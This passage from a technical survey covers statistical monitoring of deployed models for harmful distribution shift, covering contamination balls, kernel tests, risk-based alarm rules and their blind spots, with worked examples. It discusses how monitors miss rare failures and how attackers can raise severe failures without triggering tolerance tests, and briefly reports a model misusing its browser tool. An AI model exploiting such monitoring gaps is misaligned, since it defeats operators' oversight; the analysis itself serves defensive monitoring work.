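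### Small shifts that rarely get clearance

More traffic does not help if the evaluation suite is too small. With the same-topic kernel and 1,000 evaluation prompts, sampling error in the suite alone adds about 0.044 to the MMD threshold, so the operator can never give clearance at a margin of 0.04, even with unlimited traffic and no shift. Comparing traffic with the suite itself removes this error, but clearance then applies only to those 1,000 prompts and not to the distribution they came from.

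The problem is worse if the operator wants proof that Q lies in the Huber ball. *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (2025) proves, for a similar task in causal inference, that without further assumptions an equivalence test that limits false clearances to 5% also gives correct clearances at most 5% of the time. This is because every acceptable distribution is close to an unacceptable one that cannot be distinguished from it with a sample of the given size.

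The same argument applies to the Huber ball when P is continuous. Suppose one evaluation prompt in ten million concerns a particular rare disease, and deployment has no such prompts. Contamination cannot remove prompts, so ε\* is 1. Yet a sample of 10,000 deployment prompts would almost certainly look the same whether or not that topic had disappeared. Del Barrio and colleagues could compute a lower confidence limit for ε\*, but no useful upper limit exists without further assumptions. The data can therefore show that contamination exceeds 5%, but not that it is below 5%.

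Kernel distances avoid this impossibility because they give very little weight to such rare differences, but clearance then covers only the differences that the distance can detect. With enough data, a KSD equivalence test would almost always clear the traffic in the earlier mixture example, where half of P had disappeared, but an MMD test would withhold clearance at any reasonable margin. An operator who needs an upper limit on contamination itself can get one by fixing a short list of topics, each with a substantial share of P, and showing that none has lost more than the permitted fraction of its share. That limit does not cover changes within a topic.

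## Testing for worse performance instead of different inputs

Equality, tolerance and equivalence tests all measure how far the inputs have moved from P. Supporters of the fourth position prefer to measure how much more often the model fails, and they set the tolerance on that increase. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that an alarm should separate harmful shifts from benign ones, because needless alarms cause delays and raise the cost of running a model.

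Inputs can shift a lot with little loss of performance, or shift slightly with a large loss. In one of their examples, a classifier sorts points into two well-separated groups, and the first group's share falls from 70% to 30%. The smallest contamination level ε\* is then 0.57, so with enough data a tolerance test would raise an alarm at any tolerance an operator is likely to choose. But the error rate of the best classifier for the old mix rises only from 2.1% to 3.0%.

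*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* reports the opposite case, in which performance fell although the inputs seemed similar. CIFAR-10.1 is a set of 2,000 newer photographs that look very similar to the CIFAR-10 test images, but an image classifier's accuracy fell from 87% on the old set to 77% on the new one. In a heart disease data set, the individual variables had similar distributions in two groups of hospitals, but a neural network's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one, fell from 0.85 to 0.42, which is worse than guessing. The AUC of a model built from decision trees fell less, from 0.88 to 0.70, but a test that uses only the inputs would give the same result for both models.

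Measuring failures can also reveal changes that don't alter the inputs, such as a new income tax threshold or a faulty browser tool. And a tolerance of two percentage points on the failure rate is easier to discuss with a regulator than a kernel radius of 0.064.

### The alarm rule

Podkopaev and Ramdas test the null hypothesis that the risk under Q is at most the risk under P plus a tolerance Δ. Their test needs the loss on individual inputs, so someone has to grade at least some of the deployed model's replies.

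1. Choose a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and choose Δ.
2. From the graded evaluation sample, compute an upper confidence bound U on the evaluation risk. The probability that U is too low is at most 2.5%.
3. After each graded deployment reply, compute a lower confidence bound L on the deployment risk. The probability that L is ever too high is at most 2.5%.
4. Raise the alarm as soon as L > U + Δ.

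If the null is true, an alarm can occur only if L is above the true deployment risk or U is below the true evaluation risk. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 2.5% + 2.5% = 5%. This bound holds for any kind of shift.

The bounds in step 3 form a confidence sequence, a series of confidence bounds that are all correct at once with the stated probability. One way to build it uses the gambler from the definition of an e-process. For each candidate risk m, a gambler starts with one unit and bets that the true risk is higher. After a reply with loss Z, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

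1 + λ(Z − m),

where λ is the size of the bet, fixed before the reply arrives. If the true risk is m or less, this factor averages at most 1, so the wealth has at most a 2.5% chance of ever reaching 40. L is the smallest m for which it has not yet done so.

That version assumes the deployment risk is constant. When it drifts, Podkopaev and Ramdas test the running risk, which is the average risk over all inputs since monitoring began. They also switch to a confidence sequence that allows this average to change. The operator can also replace U + Δ with a fixed limit, such as a failure rate of 10%, or set the tolerance as a percentage of the evaluation risk.

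### A worked example

Suppose a model failed on 42 of 1,000 graded evaluation prompts, or 4.2%, and the operator will accept a rise of two percentage points. The exact binomial upper bound U is 5.6%, so the monitor raises an alarm when L exceeds 7.6%.

If the failure rate in deployment is 12%, the best bet against m = 7.6% is λ = 0.63. Each failure then multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.58, and each success multiplies it by 0.952. The logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of 0.0119 per reply and must reach ln 40, or 3.69, to raise the alarm, which takes about 310 graded replies. The next table repeats the calculation for other failure rates, using the best bet for each.

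| Failure rate in deployment | Rise above 4.2% | Graded replies before an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0% | 1.8 points (acceptable) | almost never an alarm |
| 6.6% | 2.4 points (harmful) | almost never an alarm |
| 9% | 4.8 points (harmful) | about 2,800 |
| 12% | 7.8 points (harmful) | about 310 |
| 20% | 15.8 points (harmful) | about 50 |

A real monitor has to learn the bet as it goes, so it would take longer.

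The second row is the failure rate from swapping the coding and medical shares in an earlier example. It exceeds the tolerance, but no amount of deployment data will reveal this, because uncertainty about the evaluation risk adds 1.4 points to the threshold. The operator would need about 10,000 graded evaluation prompts before an alarm became likely.

### Experiments with full labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the rule on simulated data with two overlapping groups, using the best classifier for a mix in which the second group has a 25% share. The classifier's error rate is 12.7% on this mix and 8.7% if the second group's share falls to 10%. The error rate rises by more than the five-point tolerance only once the share passes 44%. They used 1,000 evaluation points and up to 2,000 deployment points, and repeated each setting 250 times. Bounds that adapt to the variance of the losses detected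 harmful shifts more often and sooner than Hoeffding's bound, which does not. When the share rose in steps from 25% to 85%, the test for running risk consistently raised an alarm.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also ran conformal test martingales, which monitor a stream for any departure from independent draws from a single distribution. In one simulation the share rose slowly from 10% to 45%, a benign drift, and in another it rose from 50% to 85%, a harmful one. The martingales behaved much the same in both, even though their score was based on the true labels. They also missed a harmful shift that was present from the first input, because the distribution didn't change during the stream.

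A network trained on clean images of handwritten digits was tested on blurred, shifted or scribbled-over ones. Only shifting the digit within the frame consistently raised the failure rate by more than ten percentage points, though it is arguably the change a person would notice least. Five retrained networks gave the same result.

In another experiment, a model gave a set of possible labels for each photograph and failed if the set did not include the right one. Of three levels of fog, only the thickest consistently raised the failure rate by more than five points. Fog did less harm when the model gave larger sets. Whether a shift is harmful can therefore depend on how the operator configured the model, which a test of the inputs cannot take into account.

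### A few true labels and many guesses

Grading is often the expensive part. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, keep the alarm rule but estimate the risk from a few true labels and many synthetic ones, which a second model supplies. At each time step, the estimate is

η × A + (F − η × B).

A is the failure rate the second model estimates on unlabelled inputs, and B is the rate it estimates on the labelled inputs. F is the true failure rate on the labelled inputs, and η sets how much weight the second model's estimates receive.

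Suppose the second model finds failures in 6% of the unlabelled traffic and in 5% of the labelled replies, where human graders find them in 8%. With η = 1, the estimate is 6% + (8% − 5%) = 9%. The second model's bias affects both the 6% and the 5% and cancels on average, so the false alarm guarantee needs no assumption about the model's accuracy.

The accuracy of the guesses does affect how soon the alarm comes. If they follow the true failures closely, F − B varies less than F, which tightens the confidence bound. But subtracting B also widens the range of possible estimates from [0, 1] to [−η, 1 + η], which loosens the bound. Zhang and colleagues show that the method beats using labels alone only when the reduction in variance outweighs the wider range. They set η from past data, and η goes to zero if the guesses are unrelated to the truth.

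Their language model experiment used Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that answered questions from several public benchmarks. Each time step supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled questions. From step 200, they introduced questions that a larger model had answered wrongly, and the running risk passed the tolerance at step 280. With labels alone, the alarm came at about step 530, and with the combined estimate at about step 500. A better second model helped more:

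| Second model | Average step of the alarm, η fixed at 1 | Average step, η set from past data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

The best second model cut the delay between the risk passing the tolerance and the alarm from about 250 steps to 170. This helps, but the operator still needs well over a hundred true labels after the damage begins. Zhang and colleagues also allow a total false alarm rate of 25% unless they state otherwise, and alarms would come later under the usual 5% limit.

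In an image experiment with gradually increasing noise, the risk exceeded the tolerance at step 600. The combined estimate raised an alarm at about step 760, and the estimate from labels alone raised one at about step 800. A method by Schirmer and colleagues that uses no deployment labels raised no alarm during the experiment.

The guarantee still requires the operator to pick labelled inputs from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones. Inputs taken from user complaints would not qualify, since people usually complain after seeing a failure.

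### No labels at all

For a loan or a medical prognosis, the true outcome may not be known for years. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) trains a second model, the error estimator, to predict from an input how large the deployed model's error will be. The estimator only has to rank large errors above small ones most of the time, so its predictions don't need to be accurate.

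The method uses labelled data from before deployment to choose two cutoffs. One defines a large true error, and the other is the predicted error above which the monitor flags an input. The chosen pair is the one that catches the most large errors while keeping fewer than 20% of flags wrong. In deployment, the monitor tracks the share of inputs it flags.

Suppose 10% of evaluation inputs have large errors, and the monitor correctly flags 7% of all inputs and wrongly flags another 2%. If it flags 15% of deployment inputs, and wrong flags are still at most 2% of inputs, then at least 13% of deployment inputs have large errors. The first version of the test compares this 13% with the 10% in evaluation, after allowing for sampling error. The second version compares it with the 7% that the monitor caught in evaluation. The second version raises more alarms, but it tests something slightly different.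 If the monitor caught every large error in deployment, and large errors still made up 10% of inputs, this version could raise an alarm even though the model was no worse.

Both versions assume that wrong flags do not become more common in deployment. Amoukou and colleagues found that this held for only about half of the shifts in their experiments. They note that when it failed, the increase in wrong flags was often below one percentage point. They also say that subtracting the increase from the lower bound would restore the guarantee, but in practice the operator doesn't know how large the increase is.

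The main comparison is with a simpler method that puts the predicted errors directly into the rule of Podkopaev and Ramdas. On four tabular data sets with artificial shifts, the flagging method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. The simpler method detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The error estimators explained only 10% to 26% of the variance in the errors.

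Natural shifts were harder to detect. Amoukou and colleagues trained a model for each US state on 2014 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied each model to the other states and to later years. The flagging method caught 48% of harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. The simpler method caught 1% of harmful shifts. An alarm from this kind of monitor is therefore fairly trustworthy, but the absence of an alarm is little evidence that no harmful shift has occurred.

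Missed failures are a bigger problem for safety than false alarms. The assumption limits false alarms, but nothing limits the number of failures the estimator misses. The estimator learned to predict failures from data collected before deployment, so it may not detect a new kind of failure. In one image experiment, the model did badly on photographs of blond men, and the harmful shift was an increase in such photographs. The estimator could learn about this weakness because the calibration data already contained examples of it.

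### Comparing outlier scores

Two other methods try to measure harm without estimating the risk itself. Kamulete (2022), in *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts*, gives every input an outlier score, with higher scores for worse inputs. The score might measure how isolated an input is, how uncertain the model is about it or, if labels exist, how large the model's error is. For each threshold s, the contamination rate C(s) is the share of inputs that score above s. (This is a different quantity from the contamination fraction in a Huber ball.)

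The test, called D-SOS, compares the contamination rates of Q and P at all thresholds, with more weight on the high ones. Its statistic T is the average of

C_Q(s) × [1 − C_P(s)]²

over thresholds s drawn from the evaluation scores. If Q equals P, T is 1/12 on average. The test rejects only when T is unusually large, so a shift towards safer inputs does not trigger it.

Kamulete illustrates the choice of score with a data set of 150 iris flowers. After a random split into two parts, a test based on a classifier's ability to tell the parts apart gave a p-value of about 0.004, but scores based on isolation, uncertainty and prediction error showed no sign of harm. In another split, the second part contained only typical flowers. The isolation score again showed no sign of harm, but the uncertainty and error scores did, because many typical flowers lie where two species overlap and the model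 often confuses the two. A monitor that looks for outliers can therefore miss an increase in inputs that are difficult but not unusual.

D-SOS is also less tolerant than its name suggests. Kamulete describes the null as "not substantively worse", but the threshold for T comes from shuffling the two samples, as in an equality test. If a fraction c of deployment inputs score higher than anything in the evaluation, T rises by c/4. With 1,000 inputs in each sample, the test raises an alarm about half the time at c = 2.8%, and with 100,000 in each, it does so at c = 0.28%. Berkson's objection therefore still applies to any shift for the worse, however small.

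### Training classifiers to disagree

The disagreement test in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, named Detectron in the paper's code, assumes that the right answer to a given input doesn't change. It relies on the idea that two good models should agree on an input if the training data determine the right answer. If good models can easily disagree, the deployed model's answer is partly a guess.

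1. Train a new classifier of the same type as the deployed one. It should get the training data right but contradict the deployed model on the deployment inputs.
2. Remove the inputs on which it succeeded in disagreeing, and train another classifier on the rest. Stop after at most five.
3. Record the share of deployment inputs on which any of them disagreed.
4. Repeat the procedure 100 times with unused evaluation inputs in place of the deployment inputs.
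5. Raise an alarm if the share in step 3 exceeds 95% of those in step 4.

The training objective gives disagreement so little weight that disagreeing with the deployed model on every deployment input counts for less than getting one more training example right.

The test works with very small samples. A variant that measures how much the classifiers' predictions are spread over different answers gave these detection rates at the 5% level:

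| Shift | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 photographs | 35% | 56% | 92% |
| Tissue images from another hospital | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Heart patients from other hospitals | 45% | 88% | 100% |

The best competing method detected 42% of the tissue shifts with ten images. But all three shifts were known to be harmful, so these results do not show how often the test raises an alarm when a shift is benign. The comparison in step 5 controls false alarms only when Q equals P.

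Amoukou and colleagues give an example in which the disagreement test can raise a false alarm. A perfect classifier stays correct after the inputs shift, but the training data would also have allowed a different boundary, so a second classifier can disagree with it on the new inputs. They also compared the test with their own method on health survey data. With 2,000 deployment inputs, the disagreement test caught 96% of harmful shifts, but 61% of its alarms were false. Their method caught 40% of harmful shifts, and 2% of its alarms were false.

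Some of those false alarms may come from how the test was run. With 100 inputs and no shift, the test raised an alarm in 1,126 of 1,700 trials (66%), although it is designed to do so in only about 5%.

### Late labels and long averages

The strongest guarantees in this section depend on true labels, which often arrive late. Podkopaev and Ramdas say their test keeps its guarantee when labels are delayed, but the delay still postpones the alarm. If an operator grades 50 replies a day and each grade takes two weeks to arrive, the alarm for the 12% failure rate comes about 20 days after the shift, assuming monitoring began when the shift occurred.

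A shift that begins later takes longer to detect, because the running risk includes all the earlier successes. If the failure rate jumped from 4.2% to 12% after 10,000 graded replies, the running risk would pass the tolerance 3,400 graded replies after the jump and the 7.6% threshold 7,700 after the jump.

Zhang and colleagues defend the running average by saying they want to detect lasting deterioration, not momentary lapses. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any of them rejects. This keeps earlier good performance from masking a later decline, but it weakens the guarantee. With 5% tests, the guarantee is only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 steps. To guarantee at least 10,000 steps, an operator would have to run each test at the 0.01% level, which slows detection.

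### Wrong labels

Labels can also be wrong, and none of these methods corrects for that. Suppose graders catch 90% of failures on familiar topics but only 30% on new ones, where they don't know the right answers. Deployment has 10% new topics, as in the running example, and the model fails on half of them. The true failure rate rises from 4.2% to 8.8%, but the recorded rate rises only from 3.8% to 4.9%, and that increase is within the tolerance of two points.

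If the graders were equally unreliable everywhere, the recorded rise would shrink by a fixed proportion, and the operator could lower Δ to compensate. The problem is grading errors that increase with the shift. Zhang and colleagues can remove this bias from the second model's guesses, but only because they treat the human labels as correct.

### Failures that an average hides

The average failure rate can rise only slightly while the rate for one topic rises a lot. In the example with 50% coding, 30% writing and 20% medical questions, suppose the failure rate on medical questions doubles from 10% to 20%, while failures on coding questions disappear. The overall rate rises from 4.2% to 5.2%, and the monitor raises no alarm. An operator can run a separate monitor for each topic, but has to divide the 5% false alarm rate among them and grade enough replies on each topic.

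Rare failures are even harder to find. GPT-5.4 misused its browser tool about twenty times as often as forecast, but that was only 35 cases in 100,000. The excess is a thirtieth of a percentage point, far too small for a test with a tolerance of two points to detect.

Podkopaev and Ramdas's test can be made more sensitive to such failures by weighting some mistakes more heavily in the loss, or by using a relative tolerance, so that the test raises an alarm when the risk has, for instance, doubled. But a relative tolerance requires a good estimate of the original rate. To show with 97.5% confidence that a failure occurs in fewer than 2.5 of every 100,000 cases, a developer needs almost 150,000 graded evaluation prompts, even if none of them fails. After establishing that limit, the developer would need roughly another 10,000 graded replies from deployment to raise an alarm for a rate of 35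 in 100,000.

Until it has enough grades, a risk monitor can't distinguish a harmless new topic from a dangerous one. A test of the inputs can at least detect that the topic is new. Limiting contamination also limits how much the failure rate can rise, since 5% contamination can raise it by at most five percentage points.

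## Which shifts a contamination ball lets through, and what that means for evaluation results

If Q lies in the Huber ball with ε = 0.05, the failure rate can rise by at most five percentage points. The ball excludes some harmless shifts, and the kernel tests used in its place allow some shifts that can do a lot of harm.

### Every set of inputs must keep most of its share

Q lies in the Huber ball with tolerance ε exactly when

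Q(A) ≥ (1 − ε) P(A) for every set A of inputs.

If Q = (1 − ε′)P + ε′R with ε′ ≤ ε, then Q(A) ≥ (1 − ε)P(A) for every set A, because R can only add probability. Conversely, if this inequality holds for every set, then Q − (1 − ε)P is never negative and has total mass ε. Dividing it by ε gives a probability distribution R with Q = (1 − ε)P + εR. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* gives both forms as equivalent definitions of the ball.

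The smallest contamination level is therefore

ε\* = 1 − inf Q(A)/P(A),

where "inf" means the lowest value that the ratio reaches or approaches over all sets with P(A) > 0. For a list of categories, ε\* is the largest fraction of its share that any one category has lost, a formula that also appears in *Contamination Estimation via Convex Relaxations* (2015). Probabilists call this quantity the separation distance and have used it to study Markov chains.

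*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) points out that ε\* is not symmetric between the evaluation and deployment distributions. In the running example, new topics make up 10% of deployment, and ε\* is 0.10. If the developer had instead evaluated the model on the mix that includes the new topics, and users never raised them, ε\* would be 1. This matters for safety evaluations because they contain many adversarial prompts. If ordinary users send some kind of test prompt a hundredth as often as it occurs in the suite, ε\* is at least 0.99, and a tolerance null at any usual ε is false from the first day of deployment.

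The same source connects ε\* to classifiers. Suppose a classifier picks out the 5% of evaluation prompts that least resemble deployment traffic, and the same rule picks out only 2% of that traffic. The share of such prompts is 60% lower in deployment, so ε\* is at least 0.60, apart from sampling error.

### Added, removed and replaced inputs

The next table compares four possible deployments with an evaluation that was 50% coding, 30% writing and 20% medical questions.

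| Deployment | Coding | Writing | Medical | New topics | Total variation | ε\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 27% | 18% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 48% | 30% | 12% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| C | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| D | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.20 | 1 |

Deployment B has the same share of new topics as deployment A, the running example, but in B they have mostly displaced medical questions, which have lost two fifths of their share. Writing B as a contaminated version of P requires keeping only 60% of P and adding 40% of a distribution R with 45% coding, 30% writing and 25% new topics. Three quarters of this "contamination" is therefore coding and writing, familiar topics that are needed in R to restore the share they lose when P is scaled down to 60%.

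In D, medical questions have disappeared and the other two topics have grown in proportion. No tolerance below 1 admits this, because contamination only adds inputs. Statisticians therefore distinguish three kinds of contamination:

- Additive contamination is Huber's model, in which Q(A) ≥ (1 − ε)P(A) for every set A.
- Subtractive contamination requires Q(A) ≤ (1 + ε)P(A) for every set A, so that no kind of input becomes much more common.
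- Total variation contamination requires |Q(A) − P(A)| ≤ ε for every set A, which allows someone to remove up to ε of the probability and put it anywhere else.

*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* describes subtractive contamination as selective censoring. A filter discards some inputs before anyone sees them, and Q is the distribution of those that pass. Q meets the subtractive condition if at least a fraction 1/(1 + ε) of inputs pass. In deployment D, a filter blocks all medical questions and passes the other 80% of inputs, so the subtractive level is 0.25. For C the level is 0.20, because coding's share has grown by a fifth. A and B have no subtractive level, because 10% of their inputs are of a kind that had zero share in the evaluation.

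For any given ε, the additive and subtractive conditions each imply the total variation condition. A total variation ball of radius 0.10 admits A, B and C, while the Huber ball with ε = 0.10 admits only A.

### New users who resemble the old ones

ε\* is only a lower limit on the share of traffic that comes from a new source. Suppose 30% of traffic comes from a new group of users, whose questions are 30% coding, 30% writing, 20% medical and 20% new topics. The whole traffic is then 44% coding, 30% writing, 20% medical and 6% new topics. Coding's share has fallen by 12%, from 50% to 44%, and no other topic's share has fallen by more, so ε\* is 0.12. If the new users asked the same mix of questions as the old ones, ε\* would be zero.

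Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, study when the true share can be recovered. The traffic and P alone determine it only if the new distribution contains no hidden portion of P, a condition they call irreducibility. It holds, for instance, if the new users never ask about one of the old topics. Their result for other cases needs some extra knowledge about a single region of inputs. If account records show that old users send 79.5% of the coding prompts, the old users' share of all traffic is

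0.795 × 44%/50% = 70%,

which recovers the 30% share of the new group.

An operator who only wants to know whether the evaluation still applies can often ignore this ambiguity. New users who ask familiar questions cause no more failures than old users who ask the same ones, as long as the model treats both alike. The operator needs the true share to find out who caused a change, or to estimate how fast a new group is growing.

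### A small shift of a normal distribution

For continuous inputs, the Huber ball can exclude shifts that look trivial. Let P be a standard normal distribution and let Q be the same distribution moved to the right by m. The ratio of their densities is

q(x)/p(x) = exp(mx − m²/2).

This falls towards zero as x goes to minus infinity, however small m is. So ε\* is 1 for every shift of the mean, and no Huber ball with a tolerance below 1 contains such a shift.

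With m = 0.09, the total variation distance is only 0.036, but the share of inputs below −2 falls from 2.28% to 1.83%. That loss of about a fifth is enough to put Q outside the ball with ε = 0.05. The proportional loss grows further out and reaches half the density at about −7.7, but in practice neither distribution will ever produce an input there. A sample could therefore show that ε\* exceeds 0.05 but not that it is 1.

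The KSD ball treats this shift quite differently. Liu, Lee and Jordan (2016), in *A Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-fit Tests and Model Evaluation*, define the squared KSD as a kernel-weighted average of the difference between the two distributions' scores. Here the scores are −x and −(x − m), which differ by m everywhere, so

D(Q) = |m| √E k(Y, Y′).

The example in the section on kernel tests used a tilted kernel with bandwidth 1. If its untilted part is 1/√(1 + (x − x′)²), the kind that Liu and Briol use, the square root is about 0.68 for small shifts. The radius for a 5% tolerance was θ = 0.064, so the KSD ball contains every shift of the mean up to about 0.064/0.68 ≈ 0.09 standard deviations.

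The KSD test thus tests a weaker hypothesis than membership of the Huber ball. An alarm is evidence that Q lies outside both balls, but the test will rarely detect a shift that lies outside only the Huber ball, even with unlimited data. Liu and Briol describe this as a general drawback of robust tests that rely on such neighbourhoods.

This leniency seems reasonable for a shift of 0.09 standard deviations, but much less so when P consists of well-separated clusters. KSD could barely detect the loss of half of P in the earlier example. *Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions* (Wenliang and Kanagawa, 2020) gives a more extreme example, in which 99.9% of P lies in one cluster and 0.1% in another, and every input from Q falls in the small one. The Fisher divergence between P and Q, which is half the average squared difference between their scores, is only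 0.0000016. Shifting a single normal distribution by 0.09 standard deviations gives 0.004, about 2,500 times as much. A KSD monitor could therefore detect almost no shift even if all the traffic were about a topic that made up a thousandth of the evaluation.

Wenliang and Kanagawa's proof extends to any number of clusters of any shape, provided the clusters hardly overlap. As a partial remedy, the two researchers add noise to Q and flatten P to match. This makes KSD more sensitive to missing clusters, but it still does not reliably identify the right proportions. The kernel can matter too. In an experiment in *Controlling Moments with Kernel Stein Discrepancies* (2022), KSD tracked a change in the proportions more steadily with a Matérn kernel than with an inverse multiquadric kernel, the type used in the example above.

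### The highest failure rate the ball allows

Let r be the model's risk under P, with losses between 0 and 1. If Q = (1 − ε′)P + ε′R, the risk under Q is (1 − ε′)r plus ε′ times the risk under R. The risk under R is at most 1, and the total is greatest when ε′ = ε, so

deployment risk ≤ (1 − ε)r + ε.

No smaller bound holds without further assumptions, because the model could fail on every input from R. The next table gives the bound for three evaluation results.

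| Failure rate in evaluation | ε = 5% | ε = 1% | ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2% | 9.0% | 5.2% | 4.3% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.001% | 5.0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

At a tolerance of 5%, the bound is informative for a model that fails on 4.2% of prompts, since its failure rate can at most roughly double. But a model that fails on 0.1% of prompts could fail fifty times as often with Q still inside the ball.

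Similar arguments work for the other kinds of contamination. Under the total variation condition, the total probability of the failures can rise by at most ε, so the risk is at most r + ε. Under the subtractive condition, each kind of failure can become at most 1 + ε times as common, so the risk is at most (1 + ε)r. In the topic example, where the model fails on 2% of coding, 4% of writing and 10% of medical questions, the bounds are as follows.

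| Deployment | Additive bound | Total variation bound | Subtractive bound | Possible failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13.8% | 14.2% | none | 3.8% to 13.8% |
| B | 42.5% | 14.2% | none | 3.4% to 13.4% |
| C | 52.1% | 14.2% | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| D | 100% | 24.2% | 5.3% | 2.8% |

The last column is calculated on the assumption that prompts within each old topic follow the same distribution as before. It gives a range where the failure rate on new topics is unknown. D has the largest ε\* but the lowest failure rate, because the questions that disappeared were the ones the model failed on most. A Huber test with ε = 0.10 should eventually raise an alarm for B, C and D but not for A, although A could have the highest failure rate.

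An alarm from a Huber test therefore means that fewer deployment inputs resemble some part of the evaluation, which makes that part less relevant. The model's failure rate may not have risen. If the only purpose is to limit the failure rate, the Huber ball is stricter than necessary, because losing old inputs does harm only when worse ones replace them. Total variation distance gives nearly the same guarantee for A and a far better one for B, C and D.

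### When the bound applies

All these bounds assume that Q lies in the neighbourhood, which the absence of an alarm does not establish. The 5.1% bound is therefore conditional on contamination being below 5%, and an operator cannot report it as a confidence limit after a week without alarms.

The bounds also require ε\* for full prompts. The value for topics is never higher, because it comes from comparing Q with P on fewer sets, and it may be much lower. Suppose the topic shares stay at 50%, 30% and 20%, but a tenth of coding prompts are now attacks, worded as coding questions, that always succeed. Then ε\* is zero for topics but 0.10 for full prompts, because ordinary coding questions have lost a tenth of their share. The overall failure rate has risen from 4.2% to 9.1%.

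### Rare failures and chosen inputs

Developers want some failures, such as detailed help with a weapon, to be extremely rare. If a model fails in this way on one prompt in 100,000 from P, a 5% tolerance allows the rate to rise to about 5,001 in 100,000. At a billion prompts a day, failures could rise from 10,000 a day to about 50 million. To guarantee that the rate no more than doubles, the operator would have to set ε at about one in 100,000.

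*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses a similar mismatch of scale. Evaluation sets contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, so a developer may never see a rare failure before release. The method estimates the probability that each evaluation query produces the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities, which follow a power law in the number of queries. When extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000, it came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of misuse forecasts.

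This reduces the problem of a small sample from P, but it doesn't protect against contamination. The extrapolation describes how bad the worst queries become as the number of queries of the same kind grows. An attack that relies on a new technique is a different kind of query, and the paper notes that forecasts can be sensitive to the evaluation set.

When contamination is accidental, the failure rate is usually below the worst-case bound. For example, a new group of students asking about history will not by chance send only prompts on which the model fails. An attacker, however, looks for such prompts and repeats the ones that work. Once the attacker finds one prompt that reliably makes the model fail, R can consist of that prompt alone, and the failure rate then reaches the bound.

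An attacker can also cause many more severe failures without using up the tolerance. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day and ordinarily has ten severe failures. If attackers send 100 prompts that each cause a severe failure, the total rises from ten to 110. Yet contamination is only 0.01%, a five-hundredth of a 5% tolerance, so the tolerance null remains true and an alarm from a tolerance test would count as a false positive.

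*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* also considers adaptive contamination, where the adversary sees the whole data set before choosing what to change. An adaptive attacker who could replace a fraction ε of other users' prompts would replace only those on which the model doesn't already fail. The failure rate could then reach r + ε instead of (1 − ε)r + ε. For rare failures the two rates are almost equal, so most of the damage comes from the attacker's freedom to choose R, and seeing the data adds little.

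### A bound from the maximum mean discrepancy

MMD limits the change in risk in a different way. Liu and Gandy define it as the largest difference between the averages of a function under Q and under P, over all functions of size at most 1. The kernel determines which functions count and how to measure their size. Let ℓ(x) be the model's expected loss on input x, and write ‖ℓ‖ for its size. Dividing ℓ by ‖ℓ‖ gives a function of size 1, so

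|deployment risk − evaluation risk| ≤ ‖ℓ‖ × MMD(Q, P).

With the same-topic kernel, the size of a function is the square root of the sum of its squared values over the topics. If the model fails on 50% of prompts about new topics, then ‖ℓ‖ = √(0.02² + 0.04² + 0.10² + 0.50²) = 0.51. For deployment A, where MMD is 0.117, the bound on the change in risk is 6.0 percentage points, and the actual rise is 4.6 points.

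If the failure rate on new topics is unknown, ‖ℓ‖ could be slightly above 1, and the bound becomes 11.8 points, compared with 9.6 from the Huber ball. If the new prompts are spread over 100 topics, MMD falls to 0.062, but ‖ℓ‖ is 10 for a model that fails on all 100 topics, so the bound rises to 62 points. The guarantee is weaker even though MMD is smaller and the highest possible failure rate hasn't changed.

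The bound requires ℓ to belong to the kernel's family of functions. For a Gaussian kernel on numerical inputs, these functions are very smooth. They exclude a loss that jumps from 0 to 1 at some boundary, and a bell-shaped peak of failures whose width is below 0.71 of the kernel's bandwidth. For such losses, MMD gives no bound of this kind. If adding a short string to the prompt turns a model's refusals into compliance, the model's loss probably violates the condition where it matters most. The operator cannot check the condition on new kinds of input without grading replies to them.

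The same inequality holds for KSD, which is an MMD with a special kernel, but the norm of the loss function, ‖ℓ‖, can be very large. In the earlier example, half of P lies in a cluster at −5 and half in a cluster at 5. If the model always fails in one cluster and never in the other, and the harmless cluster disappears, the failure rate rises from 50% to 100% while D(Q) stays below 0.00001. If the inequality applies at all, ‖ℓ‖ must then exceed 50,000, so even a tiny KSD does not guarantee a small change in risk.

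### Ways to narrow the worst case

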